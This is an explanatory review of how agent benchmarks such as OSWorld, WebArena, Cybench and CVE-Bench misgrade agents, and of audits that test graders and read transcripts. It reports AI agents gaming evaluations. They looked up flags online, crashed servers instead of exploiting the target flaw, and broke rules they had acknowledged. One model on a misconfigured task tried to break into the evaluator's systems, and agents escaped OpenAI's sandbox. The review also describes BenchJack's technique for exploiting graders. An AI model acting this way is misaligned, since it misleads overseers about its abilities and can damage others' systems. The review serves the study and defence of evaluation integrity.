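| The car rental company Budget added a test to keep out automated visitors | It may never reach the booking page | Task validity |
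| The period in which a booking was possible ended | It can't do the task | Task validity |

A designer can fix the first fault by changing the grader, but the others require a new task, a different site or a way past the block. Benchmarks that use the open web throughout are more exposed to the last three. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, broken tasks caused 5 of 23 failures on AssistantBench, which sends agents to live sites. The problems included search engines that had stopped working and checks for bots.

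### Every acceptable result, and nothing else

State matching can also fail on a computer that never changes, because a task may have several correct results. One OSWorld task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. A blank line separates them, and an agent may reasonably change its spacing or leave it alone. A grader that accepts only one of these results will mark some correct work as wrong.

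With *k* independent two-way choices, such as whether to include a blank line, there are 2^*k* correct documents, so ten optional blank lines would give 1,024. Designers can't list them all, so it is better to have the grader ignore differences that don't matter. But this doesn't help with solutions nobody foresaw. For example, OSWorld's designers had marked one task as impossible because the code editor VS Code has no built-in setting for a custom background, but an agent did it with an extension.

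The Agentic Benchmark Checklist had given OSWorld the point for including every successful end state. XLANG Lab published these counterexamples in the same month. That assessment relied on the OSWorld paper's account of its own verification, which is weaker evidence than running many agents and reading the results.

A grader must also detect changes that should not have happened, and neither WebArena nor OSWorld received the point for this. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the successor to OSWorld, adds checks for harmful side effects to some tasks. One agent uploaded a project to GitLab but exposed a secret key for an online service along with the code. A grader that checked only whether the project was on GitLab would have missed the leaked key. Another agent noticed that the computer had only 398 MB of free space, downloaded 372 MB of audio anyway and filled the disk.

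τ-bench can compare its entire database with the correct one because nothing else in its environment changes. On a desktop computer, clocks, logs and temporary files change constantly, so a full comparison would fail every agent. The designer has to choose what to protect in each task, and will sometimes leave out the thing that an agent damages.

### The repaired versions

XLANG Lab spent over 400 hours, in four rounds, checking OSWorld before its release. Fifteen months later it had collected about 300 reported problems, and a team of about ten people took two months to fix them. The lab released the corrected version, OSWorld-Verified, in July 2025. The team mostly changed the graders rather than the tasks, to keep scores as comparable as possible. Graders now accept more correct solutions and often check a page's address instead of its HTML. The team also replaced some sites that block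 agents and marked tasks that further changes could break. Even so, XLANG Lab warned on its *OSWorld* site on the day of the July release that eight Google Drive tasks might fail during setup.

It isn't clear how much the repairs changed scores. XLANG Lab reran many agents, and the best scored 60.8%, but the lab did not publish a comparison of the same agents on the old and new versions. It compared the new scores with the original study's human success rate of about 72%. Some of the faults it repaired could have lowered that rate too, so people might score higher on the repaired tasks.

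OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of OSWorld, still has faults. Among the runs that Dong and colleagues audited, 8 of the 57 graded as failures were actually successes. Another two failures came from broken tasks, including one that asked for the battery level of a virtual machine without a battery.

Such errors matter more as agents improve. If an agent succeeds with probability *p* and the grader fails a share *f* of its successes, and there are no false passes, the share of its fails that are wrong is

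pf / (1 − p + pf).

With *f* at 5%, this share is 3% for an agent that succeeds 40% of the time and 31% for one that succeeds 90%. According to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard*, which reproduces the official results, Claude Fable 5 had scored 86.0% by August 2026 and the best system 90.2%. At that level, grading errors could account for a large part of the gap between an agent's score and a perfect one.

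Researchers at the software company ServiceNow and their colleagues changed WebArena more radically. In *WebArena Verified* (El Hattami, Thakkar and colleagues, 2025), they kept the copied sites but audited all 812 tasks and removed substring matching. The new version has no model judge either, according to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*. The agent fills in a form with separate fields for the kind of task, the outcome and any data it found. The grader normalises dates, currencies and similar values, so "Jan" matches "January", and compares each field with the answer key.

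An agent can't pass by pasting in a sales report, because the data field has to contain the right items. An empty reply also fails on impossible tasks, because the agent must state why the task is impossible, for example because the item doesn't exist. But an agent that always answered that the item doesn't exist might pass some tasks without looking for anything, so it would be a useful trivial agent for testing the benchmark.

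The grader also reads a record of the traffic between the browser and the site instead of looking for elements on a page. The record shows which pages the agent opened and what it changed, and it lets evaluators regrade old runs without restarting the sites. This approach prevents false passes like one ServiceNow describes, in which the original grader passed an agent that opened the right page but never reported the data the user had asked for.

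The changes reduced false fails by about 11% on the one baseline agent that El Hattami and colleagues tested. This figure does not cover false passes. Comparing scores on the "Hard" subset also requires checking the version, because the subset has 137 tasks in the paper and 258 in ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified* (2026).

Some developers have fixed the benchmarks themselves. *Surfer 2* (2025), which presents a computer-use agent, replaced WebArena's string matching with a majority vote of five GPT-4.1 judges and corrected some tasks. If each judge were wrong 10% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong less than 1% of the time. But five copies of one model will often make the same mistake, and the vote helps little when they do. The new scores are also hard to compare with those from the original grader. XLANG Lab saw teams make similar changes to OSWorld,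 modifying tasks privately instead of reporting the faults.

*OSWorld 2.0* is a new benchmark rather than a repair of OSWorld. It has 108 tasks, which take a skilled person a median of 1.6 hours, and XLANG Lab runs all 31 websites they depend on. The grader checks an average of 27 points per task. Two people complete each task themselves, and XLANG Lab then studies several agents' attempts for false passes and false fails. It describes one fault in a task that asks for the shortest walking route. If the grader checks only the stops along the way, a driving route also passes.

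The best agent completed 20.6% of these tasks, while leading agents score 79% to 83% on the original OSWorld. Agents score lower mainly because these tasks are longer and harder, so the gap doesn't measure how inflated the older scores were.

### How often model judges are wrong

*OSWorld 2.0* uses model judges for 11.5% of its total score, to grade what a program can't, such as whether an email suits its context. XLANG Lab tests each judge's instructions on correct results and on wrong ones that look similar. Published tests of judges on other benchmarks show why these checks are necessary.

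*iPrefBench* (2026), a benchmark for phone agents, gives its judge explicit criteria. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 sampled runs. *ANCHOR* (2026), which generates training data for agents, used a judge to decide whether the final screen matched a description of the task. That judge agreed with people on 87 of 100 runs (95% confidence interval, 79% to 92%). Explicit criteria may explain some of the difference, but the tasks and models also differed.

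A useless judge can still agree with people most of the time. If agents fail 90% of the tasks, a judge that marks every attempt as a failure agrees with people 90% of the time. Researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement just as the formula for multiple-choice tests corrects for guessing. The judge that fails every attempt gets a kappa of 0, while the one in *iPrefBench* gets 0.94. Kappa still doesn't separate false passes from false fails. *Catching One in Five* (2026) argues that evaluators should measure a judge's miss rate and use it to correct the reported quality.

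A judge can also appear to detect errors that it cannot see. *trajectory-judge* (2026) describes an experiment with a simulated support desk. The researchers took correct runs and inserted a fault into each, then showed a small language model only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. For four kinds of fault that left the reply unchanged, the judge flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs. The request and reply were the same in the correct originals, so it must have flagged those just as often.

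The paper recommends scoring a judge by the share of faulty runs it flags minus the share of correct originals it flags. For these faults, the score was zero when the judge read only the final message. It rose to 0.69 when the judge saw every step, and to 1.00 when the researchers also told it to check each step. Real errors may be harder to spot than a single fault inserted into a scripted run, but a judge that reads only the final message can't find a leaked key or an unsaved form.

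Stronger models don't remove the need for human checks. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model label all 150 runs in their audit using screenshots and full records, and the two models disagreed on 74. Many of those disagreements may have been about the type of failure rather than the verdict, but people had to review every one. Results from one benchmark also may not carry over to another, since Lù and Kazemnejad found no judge that excelled on all of their five benchmarks.

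### Copied sites or live ones

A copied website lets evaluators test agents years apart under the same conditions, reset the site after each run, and read its database directly. But the copy can have its own faults. WebArena's copy of Reddit limited how often visitors could make requests, which stopped some agents from finishing their tasks.

Copies also leave out much of what makes the web difficult. *WAREX* adds ordinary problems, such as network errors and unexpected pop-ups, to WebArena and two other benchmarks, and reports that agents' success rates dropped significantly. A high score on a clean copy may overstate how well an agent would do on the real site. Copies become less representative as the real sites change, and developers have time to tune their agents to the copies, as some did by writing prompts for individual WebArena sites.

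Hosting the sites can create shortcuts for agents. In about 14% of 216 runs on *OSWorld 2.0*, agents extracted hidden data from an application, and in about 33% they bypassed the visible interface. These shortcuts may be acceptable to a customer who only wants the work done, but the benchmark is meant to measure whether agents can operate software through its visible interface.

Testing agents on live sites avoids the problem of unrealistic copies, but the results are hard to reproduce. *Emergence WebVoyager* audited a live-site benchmark, found ambiguous tasks and differences in how evaluators ran them, and proposed common guidelines. Guidelines make evaluators more consistent, but results can still change when a site does, such as when a shop redesigns its checkout page.

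Copies of websites are the better choice for ranking agents or tracking progress, because a difference in scores won't depend on the date of the test. Showing that an agent can handle today's web requires at least some testing on live sites. On live sites, evaluators should run all the agents within a few days of each other. They should also have a person complete each task in the same period, to confirm that the task is still possible and that the grader still passes a correct result.

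## Cybench and CVE-Bench: when the proof of success can be obtained another way

AI developers and governments use security benchmarks to find out whether an agent can break into computer systems. In each task, the agent attacks a target built for the test, and the grader looks for evidence that a successful attack should produce. In Cybench, the evidence is a secret string that the agent must find and submit. In CVE-Bench, it is an effect on the target server, such as a new file where outsiders shouldn't be able to create one. A program can check for either kind of evidence quite reliably, but an agent can sometimes produce it without carrying out the attack.

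### What a flag proves

Cybench has 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams of hackers find and exploit weaknesses in programs or ciphers to uncover secret strings called *flags*. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) rated each task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. They also wrote a solution script for every task, which serves as an oracle solver. Without step-by-step guidance, the agents they tested solved only tasks that had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes or less.

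The grader compares the submitted string with the correct flag. An agent that has found the flag has its exact text, so the grader doesn't need to allow for alternative wordings. Flags are also very hard to guess. CAISI found that every model in its Cybench logs had tried guessing on at least one task, often by combining words from the task description, and that no guess had worked.

If success means obtaining the flag, Cybench has close to perfect outcome validity. Its weakness is in task validity. After a competition ends, teams and organisers publish write-ups of their solutions, many of which include the flag, so an agent with internet access can look it up without being able to find or exploit any vulnerability. If success instead means obtaining the flag *by attacking the target*, a looked-up flag is a false pass. A better string comparison would not catch it, because the string is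 correct. Changing the flags would help only a little, since the write-ups also explain the method.

### Three estimates of how often it happens

In late 2025, CAISI searched its old transcripts for Cybench tasks that agents had solved using solutions found online. It found three cases by GPT-5, one by o3, and none by the nine other models it lists. Hamin and Edelman give the rate as 0.3% of logs and call it a lower bound. CAISI also found that a configuration file had accidentally exposed one task's flag to the agents. An evaluator can fix that kind of leak by removing the file, but has no control over write-ups on the public web.

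In July 2026, the security company Dreadnode reported a far higher figure in *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026). It ran 22 models from seven developers on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty tasks. Each model attempted every task once under each of three sets of instructions, which gave 1,518 transcripts. The agents could search the web and open pages. An AI judge read every transcript, a program looked for signs that the judge had missed, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

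In the baseline condition, the instructions didn't mention cheating. The agents passed 210 of 506 attempts, or 41.5%, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. The share of all attempts that passed without cheating was 26.1%, which the study calls the *solve rate*. All but one of the models tried to cheat at least once.

An earlier audit, known as Meerkat, had found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench transcripts, or 3.4%. There are several reasons why the three estimates differ so much:

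- **Denominators.** CAISI divided by all attempts, while Meerkat and Dreadnode divided by successful ones. As a share of all attempts, Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes come to 15.4%. That is still about fifty times CAISI's rate, but 37.1% makes the difference look more than twice as large.
- **Definitions.** Dreadnode flagged any search for a write-up, even one that returned nothing, and any attempt to find the flag in the agent's own test environment. CAISI counted only passes that came from cheating, and Meerkat counted only confirmed use of write-ups or tampering with tests.
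- **Models.** Most of CAISI's transcripts came from older models, and the two it caught were among the newest. DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both studies, and neither found it cheating on Cybench.
- **Internet access.** Dreadnode's agents had dedicated search tools. CAISI's had to reach the web through general programming tools, which takes more initiative.

Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that other evaluators' standard instructions may already have discouraged cheating. That can't explain CAISI's low rate, because *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* says that CAISI's Cybench instructions had not prohibited looking up flags or walkthroughs. Nobody has rerun one study under the other's conditions, so we can't say how much each difference contributes.

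### How much the lookups raised scores

Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the entire 15-point gap between the pass rate and the solve rate to cheating, which probably overstates its effect. As with the copied fixes on SWE-bench Pro, the model might have solved the task without cheating, and their own results suggest that it often would have.

The other two sets of instructions prohibited cheating. The *standard* version told agents to solve the task legitimately and not to look for the flag or solution online. The *severe* version listed prohibited actions and said that any of them would mean automatic failure. The table shows the results for five of the models, out of 23 tasks.

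| Model | Passes with no rule | Of those, without cheating | Passes without cheating, standard rule | Passes without cheating, severe rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 8 | 20 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20 | 15 | 12 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 | 15 | 17 | 16 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 | 3 | 10 | 10 |

GPT-5.4 passed ten tasks in the baseline condition, but only two without cheating, so the study describes its score as inflated fivefold. When told not to cheat, however, it solved nine tasks without cheating. With the same instruction, the number of tasks Claude Opus 4.8 solved without cheating rose from eight to 20. Both models were evidently looking up answers to many tasks that they could solve themselves.

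Across all the models, the solve rate rose from 26.1% to 36.0% with the standard rule and to 34.4% with the severe one. These rates are six or seven points below the same models' baseline pass rate. That gap is a better estimate of the inflation than 15 points, but it is still rough, because a stern warning could also make a model give up early. Results for single models are noisy. Even when a model cheated in neither of two conditions, its result on a task differed between them 18.9% of the time, so Kouremetis and colleagues advise against treating differences of four tasks or fewer as meaningful.

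The inflation also varied by task. On one cryptography task, 14 models passed in the baseline condition, and all of them had cheated. With the severe rule, only five passed, four of them without cheating. On another, 17 passed in the baseline condition, five of them after cheating, and 13 still passed without cheating under the severe rule. Lookups mattered most where the models couldn't solve the task themselves, and a single correction applied to the whole score would hide this difference between tasks.

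The rules reduced cheating but did not end it. Agents attempted to cheat on 33.0% of tasks in the baseline condition, 18.6% with the standard rule and 8.5% with the severe one. Passes obtained by cheating fell from 78 to 30 to 11, and eight models still had at least one under the severe rule. Attempts that searched the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, while attempts that searched the test environment for the flag rose from 15 to 20. In seven attempts under the severe rule, the model mentioned the prohibition in its reasoning and then broke it.

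Adding an instruction is an easy way to improve a benchmark, but it makes the score depend partly on whether the model obeys it. If two models are equally skilled and only one follows the rule, the one that ignores it will score higher unless someone checks the transcripts. According to Kouremetis and colleagues, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reported a Cybench pass rate near 100% and called the benchmark "saturated" without reporting any such check.

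### Flags without a visible attack

In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) ran six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks and checked whether each transcript showed the agent exploiting the target before the flag appeared. The transcripts showed this for 62% to 87% of the flags, depending on the benchmark, with the lowest share on Cybench.

The other 38% of Cybench flags are not necessarily evidence of cheating. In a cryptography task, for instance, a model may work out the flag in its reasoning without running anything. Across the four benchmarks, human reviewers examined 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, and judged that the model had derived 115 of them and remembered nine from training. Memorised flags therefore seem to be rare. A model that remembers the method from a write-up is harder to detect, because it will carry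 out a real attack and leave a convincing transcript.

The obvious way to avoid published solutions is to use new challenges. *CTFusion* (2026) describes a system that enters agents in live competitions, before any write-ups exist. In its results, as cited by Milner and colleagues, agents scored 6.3% on live challenges and 14.4% on an older public set. Giving an agent web search raised its score from 12.59% to 24.07%, and several of the flags came from public solutions. A difference in difficulty may explain some of the gap between live and old challenges. Another drawback is that each competition can be used only once, so models released a year apart are never tested on the same tasks.

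### What an effect on a server proves

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) takes its tasks from 40 critical flaws published within six weeks in 2024, all in open-source web applications. The flaws are listed in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known security flaws. Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues set up a working copy of each application and spent between 5 and 24 hours per flaw reproducing an attack, to confirm that the task was possible. In one version of the test, the agent gets a short description of the flaw. In the other, it has to find the flaw itself.

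The grader runs beside the application and counts any of eight effects as success, including an unresponsive website, altered data in its database, and a login as administrator. Accepting all eight is sensible because one flaw can often cause several kinds of damage, and a grader that accepted only one would fail good attacks. But each additional effect is another way an agent might pass without exploiting the flaw.

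CAISI saw this happen on its own version of the benchmark, which combines some of the public tasks with private ones. Some agents overloaded the target server until it stopped responding, and the grader correctly recorded that it was down. But overloading can take down a server that has no flaw, so the outage was not evidence that the agents could exploit the flaw in the task.

CAISI found such passes in 4.8% of its CVE-Bench logs, compared with 0.3% for solution lookups on Cybench. The models that passed this way included GPT-4o and o1 as well as newer ones, and several found the same unintended routes in the same tasks. On Cybench, only o3 and GPT-5 had succeeded by looking up solutions. Even fairly weak agents can therefore exploit a benchmark if the unintended route is simple enough.

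Taking down a site's server is a real attack, and CAISI had not told the agents that they had to use the described flaw. It now tells them that they must use that flaw and that causing the effect any other way counts as a failure.

### Two repairs to CVE-Bench

CVE-Bench's designers used the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to revise it, and Zhu, Kellermann and Kang, in *CVE-Bench v2.0*, describe two main repairs.

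One problem was in the grading of attacks that extract information from a database. The grader had checked the database's log for a certain command. But a database can log a command that it never runs, so the entry did not show that the agent had extracted anything. The grader now requires data from a particular column, which the agent can supply only if it has read that column. This is much better evidence, because the attack is meant to obtain such data. The change affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5 percentage points.

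The other repair concerned tasks in which the agent has to make the web application contact a forbidden server. The grader had checked only whether something contacted that server, so the agents, which were on the same network, could pass by contacting it themselves. The team noticed the fault in a pilot, when an agent built on GPT-4o kept passing a task that should have been too complex for it. The server now accepts traffic only from the application. The change affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10 points.

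The checklist's headline claim, that it removed a 33-point overestimate, rounds up the larger of these figures. If the counts of affected tasks are right, neither figure can be the drop in the score on all 40 tasks, since nine tasks are worth at most 22.5 points and three at most 7.5. The figures may refer only to the affected tasks, in which case the repairs lowered the overall score by at most about 7 points and 1 point, respectively. Or the revision may have changed more tasks than the post says, since 32.5% and 10% of 40 tasks are exactly 13 and 4. In either case, the faults were real and the repairs sound, but a reader shouldn't subtract 33 points from an old CVE-Bench score.

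The team also fixed smaller problems. In two tasks the grader had counted a failed login as a success, and in a third anyone could open the administrator's page without a password. Several tasks used the same version of one application, which contained more than one of the listed flaws, so the team restricted each copy to keep an agent from solving all of those tasks at once. The software now generates its secret values at the start of each run, so a model can't have learned them in training.

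### Checking the cause

Neither of the main repairs deals with the overloaded server. The grader needs evidence of what made the server unresponsive, because a stricter check of the effect would only confirm that it is.

*CyberBinGym* (2026), a benchmark in which agents study a software update to work out what flaw it fixed, gets some of that evidence by comparing the faulty program with the corrected one. The agent submits an input that should make the faulty version fail. The grader runs it on both versions, and the agent passes only if the faulty one fails and the corrected one doesn't. An input that simply overwhelmed the program would probably make both versions fail. The corrected version serves as an experimental control, and the check doesn't require anyone to read a transcript.

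The comparison is harder to apply when the agent has to take over a running system. There, *CyberBinGym* creates a new flag for each attempt so that the agent can't copy an old one, and people then review how the agent got it. *ExploitGym* (2026) also requires more than the flag. An AI judge reads the transcript and decides whether the agent used the intended flaw or something easier. These checks take more work, and *ExploitGym*'s judge could be wrong, but they allow the score to support a narrower claim.

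### When the skill being tested can defeat the test

In *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026) argue that security benchmarks, unlike other benchmarks, measure a skill that could also help an agent get around the grader, which is finding weaknesses in a system. An agent may find it easier to break into the test environment than into a well-defended target, so they conclude that the environment has to be more secure than the target. They also suggest placing hidden random values in parts of the environment that an honest agent has no reason to visit. If one of these values appears in an agent's work, the evaluator knows not to trust the score.

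Their argument is about what agents can do. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how often agents try to do it. In its security tests, agents look for a flag inside a simulated network, and rules limit which systems they may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an agent as cheating if it breaks a rule or acts outside the task's scope. This definition is narrower than CAISI's, which is based on the evaluator's intent.

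Every model tried to cheat in some attempts. The rates, as given in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, were:

| Model | Attempts in which it tried to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

An AI monitor produced these figures and may have missed some cases. They describe behaviour and don't measure how far any score was wrong. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes results on a model's abilities, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, no successful cheating has affected those results. The rates are close to those in Dreadnode's study after its agents had been told the rules, although the models and tasks were different.

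Neither AISI nor Dreadnode found a clear tendency for more capable models to cheat more often. AISI thinks a model's training, including its alignment training, has a large influence on how often it cheats. Greater skill could still make each attempt to cheat more likely to work and harder to notice. Asking the models about their cheating was little help, since they described it as wrong less than half the time.

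In the most striking case, AISI had misconfigured a task so that no agent could solve it. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) confirms that the agents that escaped from OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 had likewise been stuck on their tasks and were looking for solutions.

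An impossible task mostly lowers the score in a benchmark of ordinary software repairs, but in a security benchmark it can leave a persistent agent with nothing to attack except the test itself. AISI would have caught its mistake before the test began if it had run an oracle solver on the finished setup, with the same configuration the agent would get.

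## Audits that go beyond a checklist: testing the grader and reading the transcripts

The 2025 Agentic Benchmark Checklist gave SWE-bench Verified and Cybench full marks for keeping agents away from the answers. Agents later obtained answers in both, from project histories and the public web. Newer audits rely less on what a benchmark's designers wrote about it. Some auditors attack the grader to see whether it passes work that nobody has done, and others read transcripts to see how agents passed.

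### What the checklist missed

Zhu and colleagues gave Cybench a point because agents could not directly access the container that held the answers, and gave SWE-bench Verified a point because agents could not access the host machine's files. Both reasons may be true, but agents could still reach the answers elsewhere. The SWE-bench Verified fixes were in the copy of the project that each agent received, and the Cybench solutions were on other people's websites.

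Cybench's points for verified answers, solvable tasks and an oracle solver are all based on the same section of the benchmark's own paper, which can't reveal a leak that its authors haven't noticed. The audit team ran experiments only to confirm faults already found with the checklist. It ran none on items with full marks, so an undeserved point was much more likely to go uncorrected than an undeserved zero.

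The checklist's reporting items did better. Contamination was the problem in both benchmarks, and both lost the point for measures against it, which a reader can check in a paper. But that point doesn't count towards task validity, so both still scored 10 out of 10 on that.

Reviewing a published benchmark can't catch every leak, because some arise from how an evaluator sets it up. The leftover project history came with SWE-bench's own environments, so it affected everyone who used them until the designers fixed it, and a reviewer who inspected the environments could have found it. But IQuestLab later ran outdated copies, a mistake that no review of the published benchmark would have caught. Similarly, whether agents can look up Cybench write-ups depends on the internet access each evaluator gives them. Evaluators therefore have to check their own setup too.

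### Attacking the grader

BenchJack is the tool that got a near-perfect score on SWE-bench Verified without solving any tasks. Wang and colleagues released it in May 2026 to help designers find flaws that allow this before anyone tests an agent. They collected published cases of agents gaming benchmarks and sorted the causes into eight classes. The last column of the table shows how many of the ten benchmarks they audited had a main exploit enabled by each class. Some benchmarks count in two rows.

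| Flaw class | What is wrong with the benchmark | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation failure | The agent and the grader share an environment | 4 |
| Answers shipped with the test | The agent can reach the reference solution | 2 |
| Remote code execution | The grader runs code that the agent supplied | 2 |
| Prompt injection | A model judge can mistake the agent's answer for instructions | 0 |
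| Weak string matching | The grader accepts answers that merely contain the right words | 1 |
| Gaps in the grading logic | The grader checks something easier than the task | 1 |
| Trusting untrusted output | The grader relies on results that the agent could have altered | 4 |
| Excessive permissions | The agent has powers that the task doesn't require | 0 |

When answers ship with the test, the agent can use them instead of solving the task, which breaks task validity. Most of the other classes of flaw produce false passes. Excessive permissions rarely break a benchmark alone, but they make the other flaws worse.

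The team also turned the classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions. For one question, designers run an agent that gives empty responses to every task, and treat any score above zero as a flaw. For another, they go through every input the grader reads and consider what would happen if the agent controlled it. None of the questions covers whether the tasks are solvable, so a benchmark full of impossible tasks could satisfy all 30.

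BenchJack automates the audit using a coding agent, which in the published experiments was Anthropic's Claude Code. It works in three stages:

1. *Reconnaissance.* The agent reads the benchmark's code, works out how it runs and grades tasks, and marks every place where an agent's output reaches the grader.
2. *Flaw scan.* It goes through the eight classes and records each suspected flaw, with its location, its severity and the tasks it affects.
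3. *Exploit construction.* It writes a program that tries to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, and runs it through the benchmark's official evaluation.

The program may use only the information and actions that a model would have during the test, and it may not alter the benchmark beforehand. The third stage provides evidence that a checklist can't, because a high score from a program that hasn't done the tasks proves that the grading or the isolation is flawed.

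The ten benchmarks had 8,614 tasks in total. BenchJack scored close to 100% on nine of them without solving any tasks. The exception was AgentBench, whose tasks vary too much for one exploit to work on all of them.

BenchJack also reported 219 distinct flaws, but that total is a poor measure of how bad the benchmarks are. Most of the flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark, so a single flaw could matter more than dozens of others. A working exploit proves only the flaws it uses, and the others depend on an AI auditor's judgement.

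Zhu and colleagues had also assessed four of the ten benchmarks with the 2025 checklist. They described SWE-bench Verified's evaluation process as "secure". They gave WebArena and MLE-bench the point for keeping answers from agents, but BenchJack found that agents could access answers in both.

### Repairing what the attack finds

Wang and colleagues then paired BenchJack with a second coding agent that repairs the benchmark. After each repair, BenchJack attacks the benchmark again. The loop ends when BenchJack finds no new exploit or when the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

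The first round of repairs stopped nearly all the original exploits. But BenchJack found new ones when it searched again, and the repairs had cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, remained highly exploitable. Where the repairs worked poorly, the agent and the grader were often so closely connected that changing the code could not separate them.

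The four benchmarks that responded well to repair were AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. After three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld. Wang and colleagues had chosen these four because the first repair had worked, so other benchmarks may not improve as much. A stronger attacker might also find exploits that BenchJack missed, even on WebArena and OSWorld.

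The repairs could also have made the graders reject correct work. A grader that rejected every submission would have no exploitable tasks, so designers should run an oracle solver after each repair to confirm that correct solutions still pass.

### Exploitable and exploited

The main objection to this kind of audit is that a possible exploit doesn't show that anyone's reported score was too high. On SWE-bench Verified, BenchJack could pass almost every task without repairing anything, but when Hamin and Edelman searched real transcripts, they found successful grader gaming in 0.2% of them and solution contamination in 0.1%. Those rates are lower bounds, but they are far below the share of tasks BenchJack could exploit.

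BenchJack also has an advantage over an ordinary agent, which starts with a task to do. BenchJack starts by reading the benchmark's code to find ways to defeat the benchmark, so Wang and colleagues call the audit "clairvoyant." That advantage may not last, since the code of most benchmarks is public, and models can learn it in training or look it up.

Wang and colleagues argue that designers should remove such flaws in advance, because detecting cheating afterwards is expensive and unreliable. That is a good reason to try to exploit a benchmark before releasing it. But they don't claim to have measured how much the flaws inflate scores, and someone deciding whether to believe an existing score needs the transcript to see what the agent did.

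### From exposure to a misleading score

Shao and colleagues published an audit method called HackDetect in July 2026. It breaks a misleading score into three steps: the benchmark *exposes* a shortcut, the agent *exploits* it, and the score *misleads* readers about the agent's ability.

An auditor first collects the task description, the transcript, the agent's final submission and the grader's output. Software picks out events that might matter, such as opening a protected file. A language model, GPT-5.5 by default, then judges whether each event supports the three links. The model has to cite the exact lines it relies on, and the software rejects any citation that doesn't match the saved records.

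Three cases show why the links need separate evidence. In AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks, one task was to find the smallest *sorting network* for 16 inputs, meaning a fixed sequence of comparisons that sorts them whatever their starting order. The task description mentioned a known, publicly available solution with 60 comparisons. The agent submitted that solution and got full marks, and the transcript contains no sign that it searched for a network. All three links hold if the task is meant to measure search.

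In another AutoLab task, the agent had to write a fast program for matching up two tables, and the expected results were in files it could read. The agent wrote a real program and never used those files, so its score was sound even though the benchmark had left a shortcut available.

The third case comes from WildClawBench, a benchmark of long everyday tasks. An agent asked to summarise a book chapter read the chapter and stopped, and the grader gave its empty submission a perfect score. The score was misleading even though the agent had exploited nothing, and a reviewer looking only for cheating could easily have missed it.

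To measure how much a shortcut raised a score, Shao and colleagues use the gap G from the first section, the exploited score minus the intended one. One example is Frontier Science, OpenAI's benchmark of scientific research tasks. Agents are supposed to work out each answer, but many found the scientific paper behind the task and copied from it. In a hand-labelled set of runs, those that closely matched the paper scored 0.850 on average and the rest scored 0.403, so

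G = 0.850 − 0.403 = 0.447.

By this estimate, more than half of the higher score came from the paper. The estimate compares runs that may also have differed in other ways, such as how long the agent worked. Rerunning the same tasks with the paper blocked would be a cleaner test.

Shao and colleagues give five such gaps, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Case | What raised the score | Gap |
|---|---|---|
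| WildClawBench | The grader accepted an empty submission | 1.00 |
| EdgeBench, first case | A loophole in the evaluation code | 0.859 |
| EdgeBench, second case | Repeated feedback revealed the hidden targets | 0.835 |
| Test of finding causes in data | The order of the variables gave away the answer | 0.621 |
| Frontier Science | Agents copied from the source paper | 0.447 |

These gaps of 0.45 to 1.00 are not typical amounts of inflation. EdgeBench's designers reported two of them, and another comes from the test of finding causes, which Shao and colleagues constructed to see whether their method could explain it. Only the other two come from transcripts in their main audit. Each gap also applies only to the affected runs. If one task in 100 had a gap of 1.00, the benchmark's overall score would rise by one percentage point.

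### What 2,385 transcripts showed

The main audit covered 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks. HackDetect flagged 67.0% of the Frontier Science transcripts, 66.7% of the AutoLab transcripts and at most 21.7% of those from any other benchmark. The published counts add up to 431 flagged transcripts, 331 of them from Frontier Science.

The two high rates measure different things. For Frontier Science, Shao and colleagues audited only the 494 runs that passed out of 960, so the flagged runs make up about a third of all attempts. For AutoLab, the 24 flagged tasks are those with an exposed shortcut, including several where the agent did the work honestly, such as the table-matching task. The paper's summary refers to "exposures and reward hacking" in both benchmarks, which makes AutoLab's agents look worse than they were.

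The low rates also need careful interpretation. Five of the sets, including those from SWE-bench Verified and Pro, contained only transcripts that someone had already picked out as suspicious. Another 981 transcripts came from private test suites at Tencent, where several of the researchers work, and HackDetect flagged three of them. That number may be low because agents can't look up the solutions to private tasks, but outsiders can't check these results.

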